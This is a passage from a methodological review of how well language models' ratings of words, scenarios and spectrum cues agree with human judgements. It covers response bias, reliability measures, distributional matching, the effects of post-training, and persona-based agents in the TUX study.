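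A researcher can reverse the wording of a question instead of its scale. A respondent who answers "no" to "Is this wise?" should generally answer "yes" to "Is this unwise?". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether to use a tool, and some mostly answered "no" whether or not the question was reversed. They said "yes" only 15 to 20 per cent of the time to the original wording and, with one exception, 9 to 26 per cent of the time to the reversed wordings.

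Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the same preference for "no" in five models that answered questions about legal texts in English. However, the published counts suggest the opposite for four of them. When asked whether it agreed with the first of two options, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 2,279 times and "no" 1,115 times. If it were consistent, it would have answered "yes" about 1,115 times when asked whether it disagreed, but it did so 2,004 times. Three of the other models also answered "yes" too often by this test, and GPT-4o was almost consistent. Braun compared the "no" answers to the disagreement question with the number of times each model had originally chosen the second option, although "no" now meant the first. The data show a large wording effect, but not a general preference for "no".

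Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, made the most thorough use of reversed wording. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Agreeing with "I worry about things", for example, counts towards neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the first kind of item tended to agree less with the second, and their average answers to the two kinds correlated at −0.82. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that gave high numbers to one kind of item tended to give high numbers to the other.

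Response bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, the share is 9 per cent in people (r = −0.82) and 84 per cent in models (r = 0.68). Across five personality traits, it was 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five models gave the same number to every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but their profiles still changed noticeably with the direction of the items.

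These percentages describe differences between models, and they are high partly because the models differed little in the traits. A group of nearly identical models with slight answering biases could produce the same figures. Even so, a questionnaire whose items are all worded in the same direction gives little support for claiming that one model is more anxious or daring than another.

### The five parts of a rating

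A questionnaire reduces a model to one score per trait. Kriegmair and Wulff looked for individuality in the ratings of single words. They chose 107,083 words and 14 sets of human norms, including valence, arousal, humour and gender association, and had ten open models rate every word five times on each scale. This produced 74.9 million usable ratings. For each norm, they divided every rating into five parts:

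y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, τ is the models' shared evaluation of the word, β is a given model's general bias, ι is that model's particular evaluation of the word, and ε is noise.

Suppose the overall mean on a scale from 1 to 9 is 5, and the models on average rate "thunder" 2 points higher, so τ is 2. One model's ratings across all words average 0.5 above the mean, so β is 0.5. Together these predict a rating of 7.5 for "thunder", but the model's five ratings average 8.1, which leaves 0.6 for its particular view of the word. If one of the five ratings is 9, the noise in that rating is 0.9. The model has to be asked five times because we could not tell from a single rating of 9 whether the 1.5 points above the prediction would recur. The actual statistical fit pulls such estimates towards zero to allow for chance.

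On average across the 14 norms, the shared view accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variation, particular views for 16.9 per cent, and general bias and noise together for the remaining 51 per cent. The share from particular views was smallest for valence (4.8 per cent) and largest for gender association (34.0 per cent), followed by arousal (22.6 per cent). In simulated data without any particular views, the same analysis put their share at no more than 0.033 per cent, so the result is not a by-product of the method.

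Kriegmair and Wulff then tested whether a model's deviations on 13 norms could predict its deviations on the remaining one. They predicted it 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did. This suggests that each model has its own pattern of deviations, although the ratios do not show how accurate the predictions were.

The models' average correlations with human norms were moderate, from 0.48 to 0.67. On every norm, averaged random replies correlated slightly better than deterministic ones. Averaging cancels some noise and allows scores between whole numbers, so this doesn't show that randomness makes a model's judgement more human.

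The study is good evidence that models have lasting responses to particular words that a general preference for high or low numbers cannot explain. It is weaker evidence that they have evaluative stances of their own. The ten models differed least in their views of particular words on valence, the most clearly evaluative scale. Rating a word as masculine or feminine does not evaluate it, and the morality scale measured whether a word relates to morality, not whether the thing it names is right or wrong.

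Some of what the analysis counts as a particular view may also be a habit. The general bias term accounts for a model that rates everything half a point too high, but not for one whose ratings are too extreme. If the shared views of two words are +2 and −2, and a model stretches them to +3 and −3, its average is unchanged. The analysis then finds no general bias and records particular views of +1 and −1. The cross-norm test is evidence that stretching is not the whole explanation, because stretched versions of the shared view should help to predict other models as well. A model that consistently misunderstands a rare word would also appear to have its own view of it.

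Each norm had one fixed prompt, so a model's reaction to the prompt's wording could be mistaken for its view of the word being rated. Valence is a partial exception because the models rated how positive and how negative each word was in separate questions. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other, which cancels a preference for high numbers. Repeating the other norms with the scale anchors reversed would show how many of the particular views remain.

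### Estimating a rater's severity

Rasch measurement, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, offers another way to separate raters from what they rate. It treats a rating as a series of steps, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", and estimates the odds that a rater takes the next one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, including whether a comment insults its target or calls for violence. Their equation is

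log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − tₖ

Here pₖ and pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of choosing step k and the step below it, θ is the comment's hatefulness, and δ is how hard the question is to endorse. The rater's severity (reluctance to call comments hateful) is α, and tₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching step k.

If a comment has θ = 1, a question has δ = 0.5 and a step has tₖ = 0, the log odds for a rater with a severity of 0 are 0.5, so the higher step is e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely as the lower one. For a rater with a severity of −1, it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely. Only the rater's severity differs between the two cases. On a spectrum from "stressful" to "thrilling", severity would be a reluctance to call anything thrilling.

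Sachdeva and Boudol took the values for comments and questions from an earlier human study, held them fixed, and estimated the models' severities on the same scale. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

Reversing the order of the questions made most of the nine models more severe. The change was statistically significant in the four least capable models, where it cut the odds of choosing a higher step by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. So severity can depend on the questionnaire, even though the equation treats it as a property of the rater.

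A single severity score also hides differences between questions. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but were more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. After reading the comments with the largest disagreements, the researchers suggest that models take the severe questions more literally than people do.

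A more basic limitation of Rasch measurement for evaluative agreement is its assumption that raters differ in their thresholds but broadly agree about which items rank higher. If one person finds bungee jumping thrilling and parties dull, and another feels the reverse, no pair of severities can describe their ratings. Such differences appear as poor fit in a Rasch analysis, but they are what a study of person-specific agreement is meant to detect.

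### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that would recur if the measurement were repeated. If stable differences between cues contribute a variance of 4 and noise contributes a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The intraclass correlation also expresses agreement between ratings as the share of variation they have in common. Its value depends on what the researcher counts as disagreement. Suppose the shared view of the words has a variance of 4, general bias 1, particular views 2 and noise 3, for a total of 10.

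| Ratings compared | Calculation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One reply from each of two models | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| The same, ignoring general bias | 4/9 | 0.44 |
| Two replies from one model | (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 3) | 0.67 |
| Two averages of five replies from one model | (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 3/5) | 0.91 |

General bias drops out of the last two rows because it is the same in every reply from one model. The 32.1 per cent that Kriegmair and Wulff found for the shared view corresponds to the first row. Single replies from two different models therefore had an intraclass correlation of about 0.32 on average, which is low. Calling a model's ratings "reliable" means little unless the researcher says which of these comparisons they mean.

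Noise also lowers the correlation between two sets of ratings. The usual correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If a model's ratings correlate with human averages at 0.48 and both sets have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.48/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.60. With reliabilities of 0.6 it would be 0.80, so underestimating reliability can make a moderate match look strong. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two sets are unrelated. If an ambiguous anchor shifts the ratings of people and models in the same way, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

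### Reliable answers that measure something else

A response bias can be highly repeatable, so a reliable score is not necessarily valid. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* reports that psychologists conventionally treat such habits as part of the error in a score. However, common reliability statistics can count them as signal. Meyer and colleagues found this with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to different items rise and fall together. On questionnaires where all or nearly all items were scored in the same direction, the models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Where about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to around zero.

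Agreement between raters can mislead in the same way. In the study by Sachdeva and Boudol, the nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet some higher answers on the violence scale required less hatefulness than the answers below them, so the models were not using it as a scale of increasing degree.

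Huynh separated consistency from success in the game where a player chooses a description from a menu to identify a hidden pair of objects. For "grapefruit" and "faucet", the best-fitting description is "about the size of a football", but it also fits many other objects. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but rules out more objects. Huynh scored each choice by how much it would help a listener identify the pair. The most helpful choice scores 1, always choosing the best-fitting description averages 0.691, and random choice averages 0.459.

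To test whether the models responded to the items, Huynh showed each item twice with the options in different orders and counted how often a model made the same choice. The baseline was the rate of repeated choices expected from each model's overall preferences, since a model that chose one option 93 per cent of the time would repeat itself about 87 per cent of the time without considering the item. All 21 combinations of seven models and three scoring rules exceeded this baseline, but in eight of them the helpfulness of the choices could not be distinguished from that of random choices. One of the eight had the fourth-highest consistency of all 21, although its helpfulness was only 0.022 above random. Across the combinations, the correlation between consistency and distance from random choice was only 0.30.

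Six of the eight came from two models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how often current leading models would fail. With 125 items, the study could also have missed a small advantage over random choice. Only the size scale could be analysed, because the models did not respond reliably to the items on the other three. But one clear case is enough to show that consistent, item-specific answers need not reflect the quality a researcher wants to measure. Huynh could calculate how random and ideal players would score. A spectrum test has no ideal answer, so its outside reference has to come from people's placements.

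## Agreement with the average person and with the spread of opinion

A model can match the average human placement of a cue without matching how people's placements vary. In this made-up example, five people each place "a large party" once on a scale from 0 (leaving early to rest) to 1 (staying late to meet people). Two models each place it five times on the same scale.

| Respondent | Placements | Average | Wasserstein distance from the people |
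|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Model A's average matches people's average exactly, but its answers don't reflect that some people go home early and others stay to the end. Model B's average is too high, but its answers vary as much as people's do.

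The Wasserstein distance compares two whole sets of answers by measuring the smallest average distance that the answers in one set have to move to turn it into the other. If both sets have the same number of answers, it equals the average gap between answers paired in order from lowest to highest. For Model A this gives (0.35 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.35)/5 = 0.22. For Model B every gap is 0.10, so the distance is 0.10.

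The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, and that gap accounts for all of Model B's distance. A model that reproduces the full distribution of opinion scores 0, so hedging has no advantage here, whereas it does when the measure is the average distance from individual people. The Wasserstein distance would also be 0 if the model gave Ana's answer to Tom and Tom's to Ana, because it measures how well the model matches the population's answers rather than each person's.

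### Guesses from a Wavelength clue

*On the Same Wavelength?* made both comparisons, using 708 participants living in the United States. The researchers set two targets on each of their 50 spectrums, which made 100 problems. Five people wrote a clue for each problem, and the researchers added one of their own. Fifteen people then guessed the target from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue that brought guesses closest to the target. Another 25 people guessed from that clue, for 40 guesses per problem.

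Thirteen models guessed from the same clues: three sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, plus DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Larger models did better within each family, and in most families the best model's guesses had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. With human clues, people missed the target by an average of 8.98 points on the 100-point scale, and Qwen3 32B missed by an average of 9.85.

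The models matched the spread of guesses less well. They usually put most of their probability on a few values, while people's guesses covered a wider range. When the researchers had the models also consider which other clues the clue-giver could have chosen, the Wasserstein distance from the human guesses was 12 to 13 points for Qwen3 32B and about 21 for Llama 3.2 3B. Two groups of 40 people would differ somewhat by chance, so even a perfect model would not get a distance of 0.

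Several features of the design favour a high correlation. The researchers chose the less subjective spectrums and kept the clues that people understood best. They also spread the targets fairly evenly from 0 to 100, so a model that interpreted the clues only roughly would still put them in about the right order. The task was to estimate what a clue-giver meant by a clue such as "early winter", not to report one's own feelings about it. The correlations therefore show that good models place clues on scales such as hot to cold much as Americans do, but agreement on a more subjective scale, such as stressful to thrilling, could be much lower. The design cannot explain the models' narrow spread in the same way, because choosing clear clues should have reduced disagreement among people too.

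The models also wrote clues. Qwen3 32B guessed more accurately from its own best clues (6.79 points from the target) than from human clues (9.85 points). People guessed more accurately from human clues (8.98 points) than from the model's (11.61 points), though the last figure is less certain because only five people guessed from each of the model's clues.

### Words and pictures that people have already rated

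Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had models rate words and pictures that already had large sets of human emotion ratings. Each model did each task twenty times. On one set of pictures, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. On a list of English words, the correlations were 0.79 for arousal, 0.90 for valence, and between 0.89 and 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Agreement was weakest overall for arousal, perhaps partly because people are less consistent about what arousal means.

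On every scale, a model's twenty ratings of an item varied less than the ratings of many people who each rated it once, even though the prompt told the models to use the full range. The result shows that twenty runs of GPT-4o are a poor substitute for twenty people. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is more consistent than a person, because one person who rated a picture twenty times would presumably also vary less than twenty different people.

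*Psycholinguistic Word Features* compared eight models with two sets of word norms. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words, and the study used seven of their nine scales. The models generally agreed more closely with people on arousal, valence, concreteness, familiarity and imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind) than on dominance and gender association. The Lancaster norms measure how strongly people experience 39,707 concepts through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and the sense of the body's internal state. The models agreed with people much less on these ratings. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Gemma 2 9B gave it 0.01. Models that can process images did no better than the others on the sight ratings.

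Valence is the most evaluative of these scales and one that models do well on. However, a correlation over thousands of words depends mostly on easy contrasts, such as between "murder" and "picnic". It can be high even if a model is unreliable about "party" and "beach", where people's opinions differ.

Newer models still fall somewhat short of human-level agreement. In *The Grounding Gap*, 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models tended to do better.

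That trend may not hold for every scale. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words. Agreement rose with estimated model size on all but two of the ten scales, animacy and emotion. Emotion was the only scale that ran from very negative to very positive. Perhaps even the weakest model already rated emotion fairly well, leaving less room to improve.

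Good agreement on one kind of norm is also weak evidence of good agreement on another. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that models' estimates of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with the human data. Training the models on a few hundred human examples generally aligned their estimates with that data.

### Moral ratings

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison with 30 of these scenarios, new human raters and four models. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The correlations were higher, from 0.97 to 0.99.

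In the published averages, people rated all 30 scenarios as either clearly good or clearly bad. A respondent would therefore correlate with those averages at 0.99 just by giving every good act one score and every bad act another.

GPT-4o-mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4, also reached 0.99. But its average rating was more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios, with a typical gap of about 0.9 points. It matched the spread of people's ratings less closely. People's ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation (SD) between 1.0 and 2.4, while the SD of the model's ten replies was below 0.3 for all but one scenario. For releasing wrongfully convicted prisoners, people's ratings averaged 2.60 (SD 2.19) and the model's averaged 3.86 (SD 0.11).

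The same exaggeration appears in versions of the Moral Machine experiment, which tests judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto (2024) found that larger models' choices closely matched people's overall preferences but followed them almost without exception, while people were divided.

Recent models also match the majority well. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 chose the same moral label as most human annotators 88 to 89 per cent of the time. The annotators and models also picked the commonsense principles behind each judgement, and the study measured overlap as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one picks honesty and fairness and the other fairness and loyalty, the overlap is one third. Overlap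 averaged 0.350 between people and models, 0.420 between people, and 0.687 between the leading models. So people often disagree about reasons even when they agree on a verdict, and the models' reasons resemble one another far more than they resemble people's.

### Changing a word or two

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to familiar wording. They rewrote each of the 30 scenarios so that it looked almost the same but meant something different. They then had the models rate both versions and randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate one or the other.

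| Original and changed wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour / mosquito gets in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

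Rewriting the scenarios changed people's average ratings by a mean of 2.20 points. The mean change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments. On the rewritten scenarios, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

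Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not substitute them for participants. The evidence against the two GPT models is strong, because a model that rates the mosquito scenario −3.28 cannot be evaluating scenarios as people do, however well it did on the neighbour.

The wider conclusion is less secure. The researchers wrote the 30 changes to expose this weakness, so the size of the fall doesn't indicate how often a model would misjudge an ordinary cue. Some of the rewritten scenarios are also absurd, such as one in which a man stops his wife from leaving Earth. The correlation between ratings of the two versions was 0.54 for people and 0.80 for Llama, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Other tests did show that Llama and Centaur responded to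 the changes differently from people. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, which may well account for details such as the mosquito.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that extra training improved Centaur's predictions of people's responses in experiments outside its training set, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations. Schröder and colleagues, however, found that Centaur did no better than the original Llama on the rewritten scenarios. Both findings can be true, because a model can predict responses in new experiments of a familiar kind without detecting that one word has changed.

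A spectrum test could include the same kind of check with little extra work. If a model places both "bungee jumping" and "bungee jumping without a rope" at 0.80, its agreement with people on the first cue is very weak evidence of alignment.

### Published norms in the training data

Researchers have published many norms as open data, so a model may have been trained on the averages that it appears to reproduce. Its ratings would then agree with people's because it had memorized those averages, and the agreement would not show that it makes similar judgements.

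*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found evidence that models have memorised widely used questionnaires, including a 44-item personality inventory and a 40-item questionnaire about values. Larger models generally showed more memorisation, up to a point. Memorisation is a serious problem for studies that give models those questionnaires. The finding is weaker evidence that models have memorised word norms, because remembering a questionnaire's items is different from remembering thousands of average ratings.

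Some results are hard to explain as copying of published human ratings. Participants in the Wavelength study wrote new clues and made new guesses, so the averages could not have been in the models' training data, yet the best models correlated with them at above 0.9. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* found poor agreement with the Lancaster norms, even though the norms had been public for years. Gemma 2, for example, gave "lemon" a taste rating of 0.01, which would be unlikely if models routinely reproduced published norms.

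Copying could still raise the correlations on particular lists, especially old and popular ones. Using new cues avoids this problem more reliably than searching the training data, which most developers do not release.

### Agreement without a scale

Models agree with people much more on ratings than on what they say about a word unprompted. In the main experiment of *The Grounding Gap*, models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, following the instructions given to people in an earlier study. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers correlated its share of people's answers for each word with its share of a model's answers, then averaged the four correlations.

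No model exceeded 0.38, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best result was about 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. In the main experiment, the models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states, and larger models did not do reliably better.

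The human ceilings make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because they describe how well the averages of two groups of people would match, whereas each model was a single respondent answering ten times. One person's ten lists would not match a group's average at 0.97 either. But the models' answers also resembled each other more than they resembled people's, so individual quirks cannot fully explain the gap.

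### Why models resemble the average

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Different writers continue the same sentence differently, so this training rewards a model for representing the whole range of what people write. If a prompt asks where to place "a large party" and says nothing about the respondent, nothing in it favours one kind of writer over another, and the average of the model's answers will tend to blend their views.

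An average is also easier to predict than one person's answer, because individual tastes and careless answers largely cancel out in the mean of 40 human guesses. Averaging a model's replies similarly removes much of their noise. The two averages can therefore correlate very highly even if individual human and model answers are hard to predict.

The narrow spread comes partly from prediction itself. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) used language models and ordinary statistical methods to predict people's survey answers from limited information about them, and both produced answers that varied too little. When you know little about someone, your best guess is close to the average, which is why Cronbach's best judge distinguished only cautiously between people.

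The language models in that study produced more realistic variety than the statistical methods, although their individual predictions were less accurate. The models' answers kept nearly normal variance on partisan questions but lost much of it on questions of personal judgement, which are closer to evaluative spectrums. A model could in principle avoid this loss by drawing at random from the plausible answers instead of always giving its best guess.

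### How training narrows the answers

After the first stage, developers turn the raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of good replies. They often then train it on preference judgements from people or other models. This training, called post-training, seems to remove a good deal of variety.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions. It drew ten replies to each question and grouped those with similar wording. The base model's replies formed 9.26 groups per question on average, while the assistant's formed 3.58. But the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where a wider variety of answers is not necessarily better.

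*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) used answers to the World Values Survey, where researchers want to reproduce the variety in people's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B produced answers with 1.22 times the human spread. Instruction tuning cut this ratio by 0.63 while raising accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and preference training then raised the ratio by 0.05. Of all the models tested, the base model had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the human answers. The most accurate model, which had been further trained on the survey itself, kept only half of the human spread. Choosing a model by accuracy would therefore have selected one of the worse representations of how opinion varies.

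Repeated answers can vary widely because people hold firm but different views or because they all waver in the same way, so a wide spread alone does not show that people differ. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) separated the two cases by asking every simulated person twice which colour they associated with a word. The same method can be applied to placements. If Ana answers 0.2 and then 0.3, and Tom answers 0.7 and then 0.8, each person's two answers differ by 0.1, but Ana's answers differ from Tom's by 0.5 on average. The gap of 0.4 between these figures indicates a real difference between Ana and Tom. If the figures were equal, the answers would give no evidence that they differ.

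Murthy and colleagues tested ten models with 7 billion parameters, most of them in pairs with and without preference training. On the colour task, none came close to the human gap of 15.82 units of colour difference. A second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. People's answers suggested several distinct concepts more often for politicians than for animals, but the models' answers generally did not show this difference. Preference training tended to reduce variety on both tasks, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. Adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt increased variety more than describing a person did, which suggests much of the extra variety was noise.

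The loss here occurred at a different stage than in the World Values Survey results, where instruction tuning caused it. The two studies used different measures and models of very different sizes, so they don't show which stage matters more.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on tasks where people's answers vary. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7, but it had a larger effect on confidence. When Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' World Values Survey answers, instruction tuning lowered accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, but it made the model far too confident when it was wrong. The loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the answer a person actually chose, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as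 is usual, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 22 per cent (e^−1.50) to less than 2 per cent (e^−4.10).

Post-training changes more than a model's confidence. Binz and colleagues tested base models and their assistant versions on experiments with 208,021 participants, and found that post-training made the models worse at predicting people's responses in almost every direct comparison. Accuracy also fell, so the assistants had not merely become too certain of the same top answers. The average effects were small, from 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

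*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* provides some contrary evidence. It compared two models with versions edited to remove their safety training. After the edit, the variance of the answers, as a share of the human variance, rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3. This does not contradict the base-model comparisons, because removing safety training afterwards does not turn an assistant back into a base model, but it is evidence against attributing the whole effect to safety training.

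The narrowing is also not inevitable. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on tasks from more than 40 data sources, showing them many valid answers to the same kind of question and scoring only the probability they gave to each answer. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, these models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) explains that going back to base models is unattractive because they follow instructions poorly, even though they match the range of opinion better. In a spectrum test, a base model is of little use if it continues the questionnaire with more questions instead of answering.

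Using several different assistants may not restore the variety either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models and 47 people answered the 40-item values questionnaire. The models' value profiles all correlated with each other above 0.85, except for Gemini's, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. The correlations between people varied widely. The models may have memorised this questionnaire, which could have made them look more alike than they are.

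### Whose average it is

The average judgement in these studies often comes from a small and unusual group. All the guesses in the Wavelength study came from US residents. Kriegmair and Wulff describe the raters behind the Glasgow norms as 829 members of the University of Glasgow community. The 20 Mandarin speakers in the study by Hong and colleagues were aged 20 to 30, and 16 were women. A model that correlates at 0.9 with one of these averages may not correlate equally well with the others.

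Training data can have the same limitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Delphi, a model that learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans who did paid online tasks. The survey also cites Jin and colleagues (2025), who gave models Moral Machine dilemmas in different languages and found that the models agreed well with people in some languages and poorly in others. Since the dilemmas were the same, the language of the prompt evidently affects whose judgements a model reproduces.

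The evidence is mixed. Schröder and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, cite research by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o agreed well with moral judgements across a range of cultural contexts. Agreement may well be broad on acts that nearly every society condemns and weaker where societies differ.

A pooled average can hide differences between countries. If people in one country place "a large party" at 0.2 on average and people in another at 0.8, the pooled average of two equal samples is 0.5. A model that answers 0.5 matches the pooled average but is 0.3 away from each country's average. A model that answers 0.8 in both languages looks worse on the pooled figure, although it matches one country exactly. Comparing the model with each country's average, in that country's language, would reveal each model's errors.

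## Agreement with a particular person

A model can match a country's average answers and still be far from the answers of any one person who lives there. To test agreement with an individual, a researcher has to give the model a description of that person. The model's answers should then be closer to the person's than a typical answer would be.

### How the TUX study worked

Li and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and kept the 241 who passed three attention checks and spent at least three minutes on the placements. Participants first filled in short questionnaires measuring eight traits: the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), cognitive empathy (working out what other people feel), rational ability and narcissism. Another questionnaire covered five decision-making styles, such as intuitive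 and avoidant.

The researchers wrote 22 cues and chose six as a core set, which 233 of the 241 participants completed. Participants placed about 12 cues on average and rated their confidence in each placement from 1 to 5.

The 200 agents were invented characters, not copies of participants. Each began as a demographic profile, with details such as age, city, education and family income. A language model then answered 45 interview questions in character, on subjects including childhood, health, the monthly budget and hopes for the future. Software stored each answer as a memory that the model could draw on in later answers.

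When an agent had to place a cue, the software ranked its memories by importance, recency and similarity in meaning to the cue. It then added the highest-ranked memories to the prompt, along with the demographic profile and the task. The agents also filled in the trait questionnaires, so the researchers could calculate how similar each agent was to each person. The researchers ran all 200 profiles on four small open models, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

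The following made-up pair shows how the six core cues produce a score.

| Cue | Left anchor (0) | Right anchor (1) | Person | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coworker takes credit for your idea | Confront them | Let it go | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A large party | Leave early | Stay late | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Planning a weekend trip | Detailed itinerary | Go with the flow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
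| Quitting a stable job for a start-up | Uncomfortable | Excited | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Bungee jumping | Stressful | Thrilling | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Beach | Calm | Crowded | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The gaps add up to 2.00, so TUX is 1 − 2.00/6 = 0.667. This is also the average score that Li and colleagues found for people and their most similar agents. A person and their most similar agent therefore still differed by about a third of the scale on a typical cue.

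### The nearest agent and the average agent

Li and colleagues predicted that people would agree more with agents whose traits resembled their own. In the main model, Qwen3-14B, people's agreement averaged 0.6670 with the agent whose eight trait scores were closest to theirs and 0.6507 with the average agent.

The difference is less than two points on a 100-point scale, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The effect size is 0.27, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across people. If those differences are normally distributed, about 61 per cent of people scored higher with their nearest agent than with the average agent.

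| Model | Nearest agent | Average agent | Difference | Effect size | Repeatability of placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.6670 | 0.6507 | 0.0163 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6739 | 0.6618 | 0.0121 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.6504 | 0.6410 | 0.0094 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6400 | 0.6357 | 0.0044 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The last column is an intraclass correlation between repeated attempts by the same agents.

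Li and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B as their main model partly because it had the largest difference. Choosing a model this way tends to exaggerate a result, and the average difference across all four models is only about 0.011. Their better reason was that Qwen3-14B's placements were much more repeatable, since random variation in an agent's answers makes its distinctive judgements harder to detect. The difference was positive in every model, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But switching models changed the average agent's score by up to 0.026, which is larger than the difference from matching people with similar agents in any of the models.

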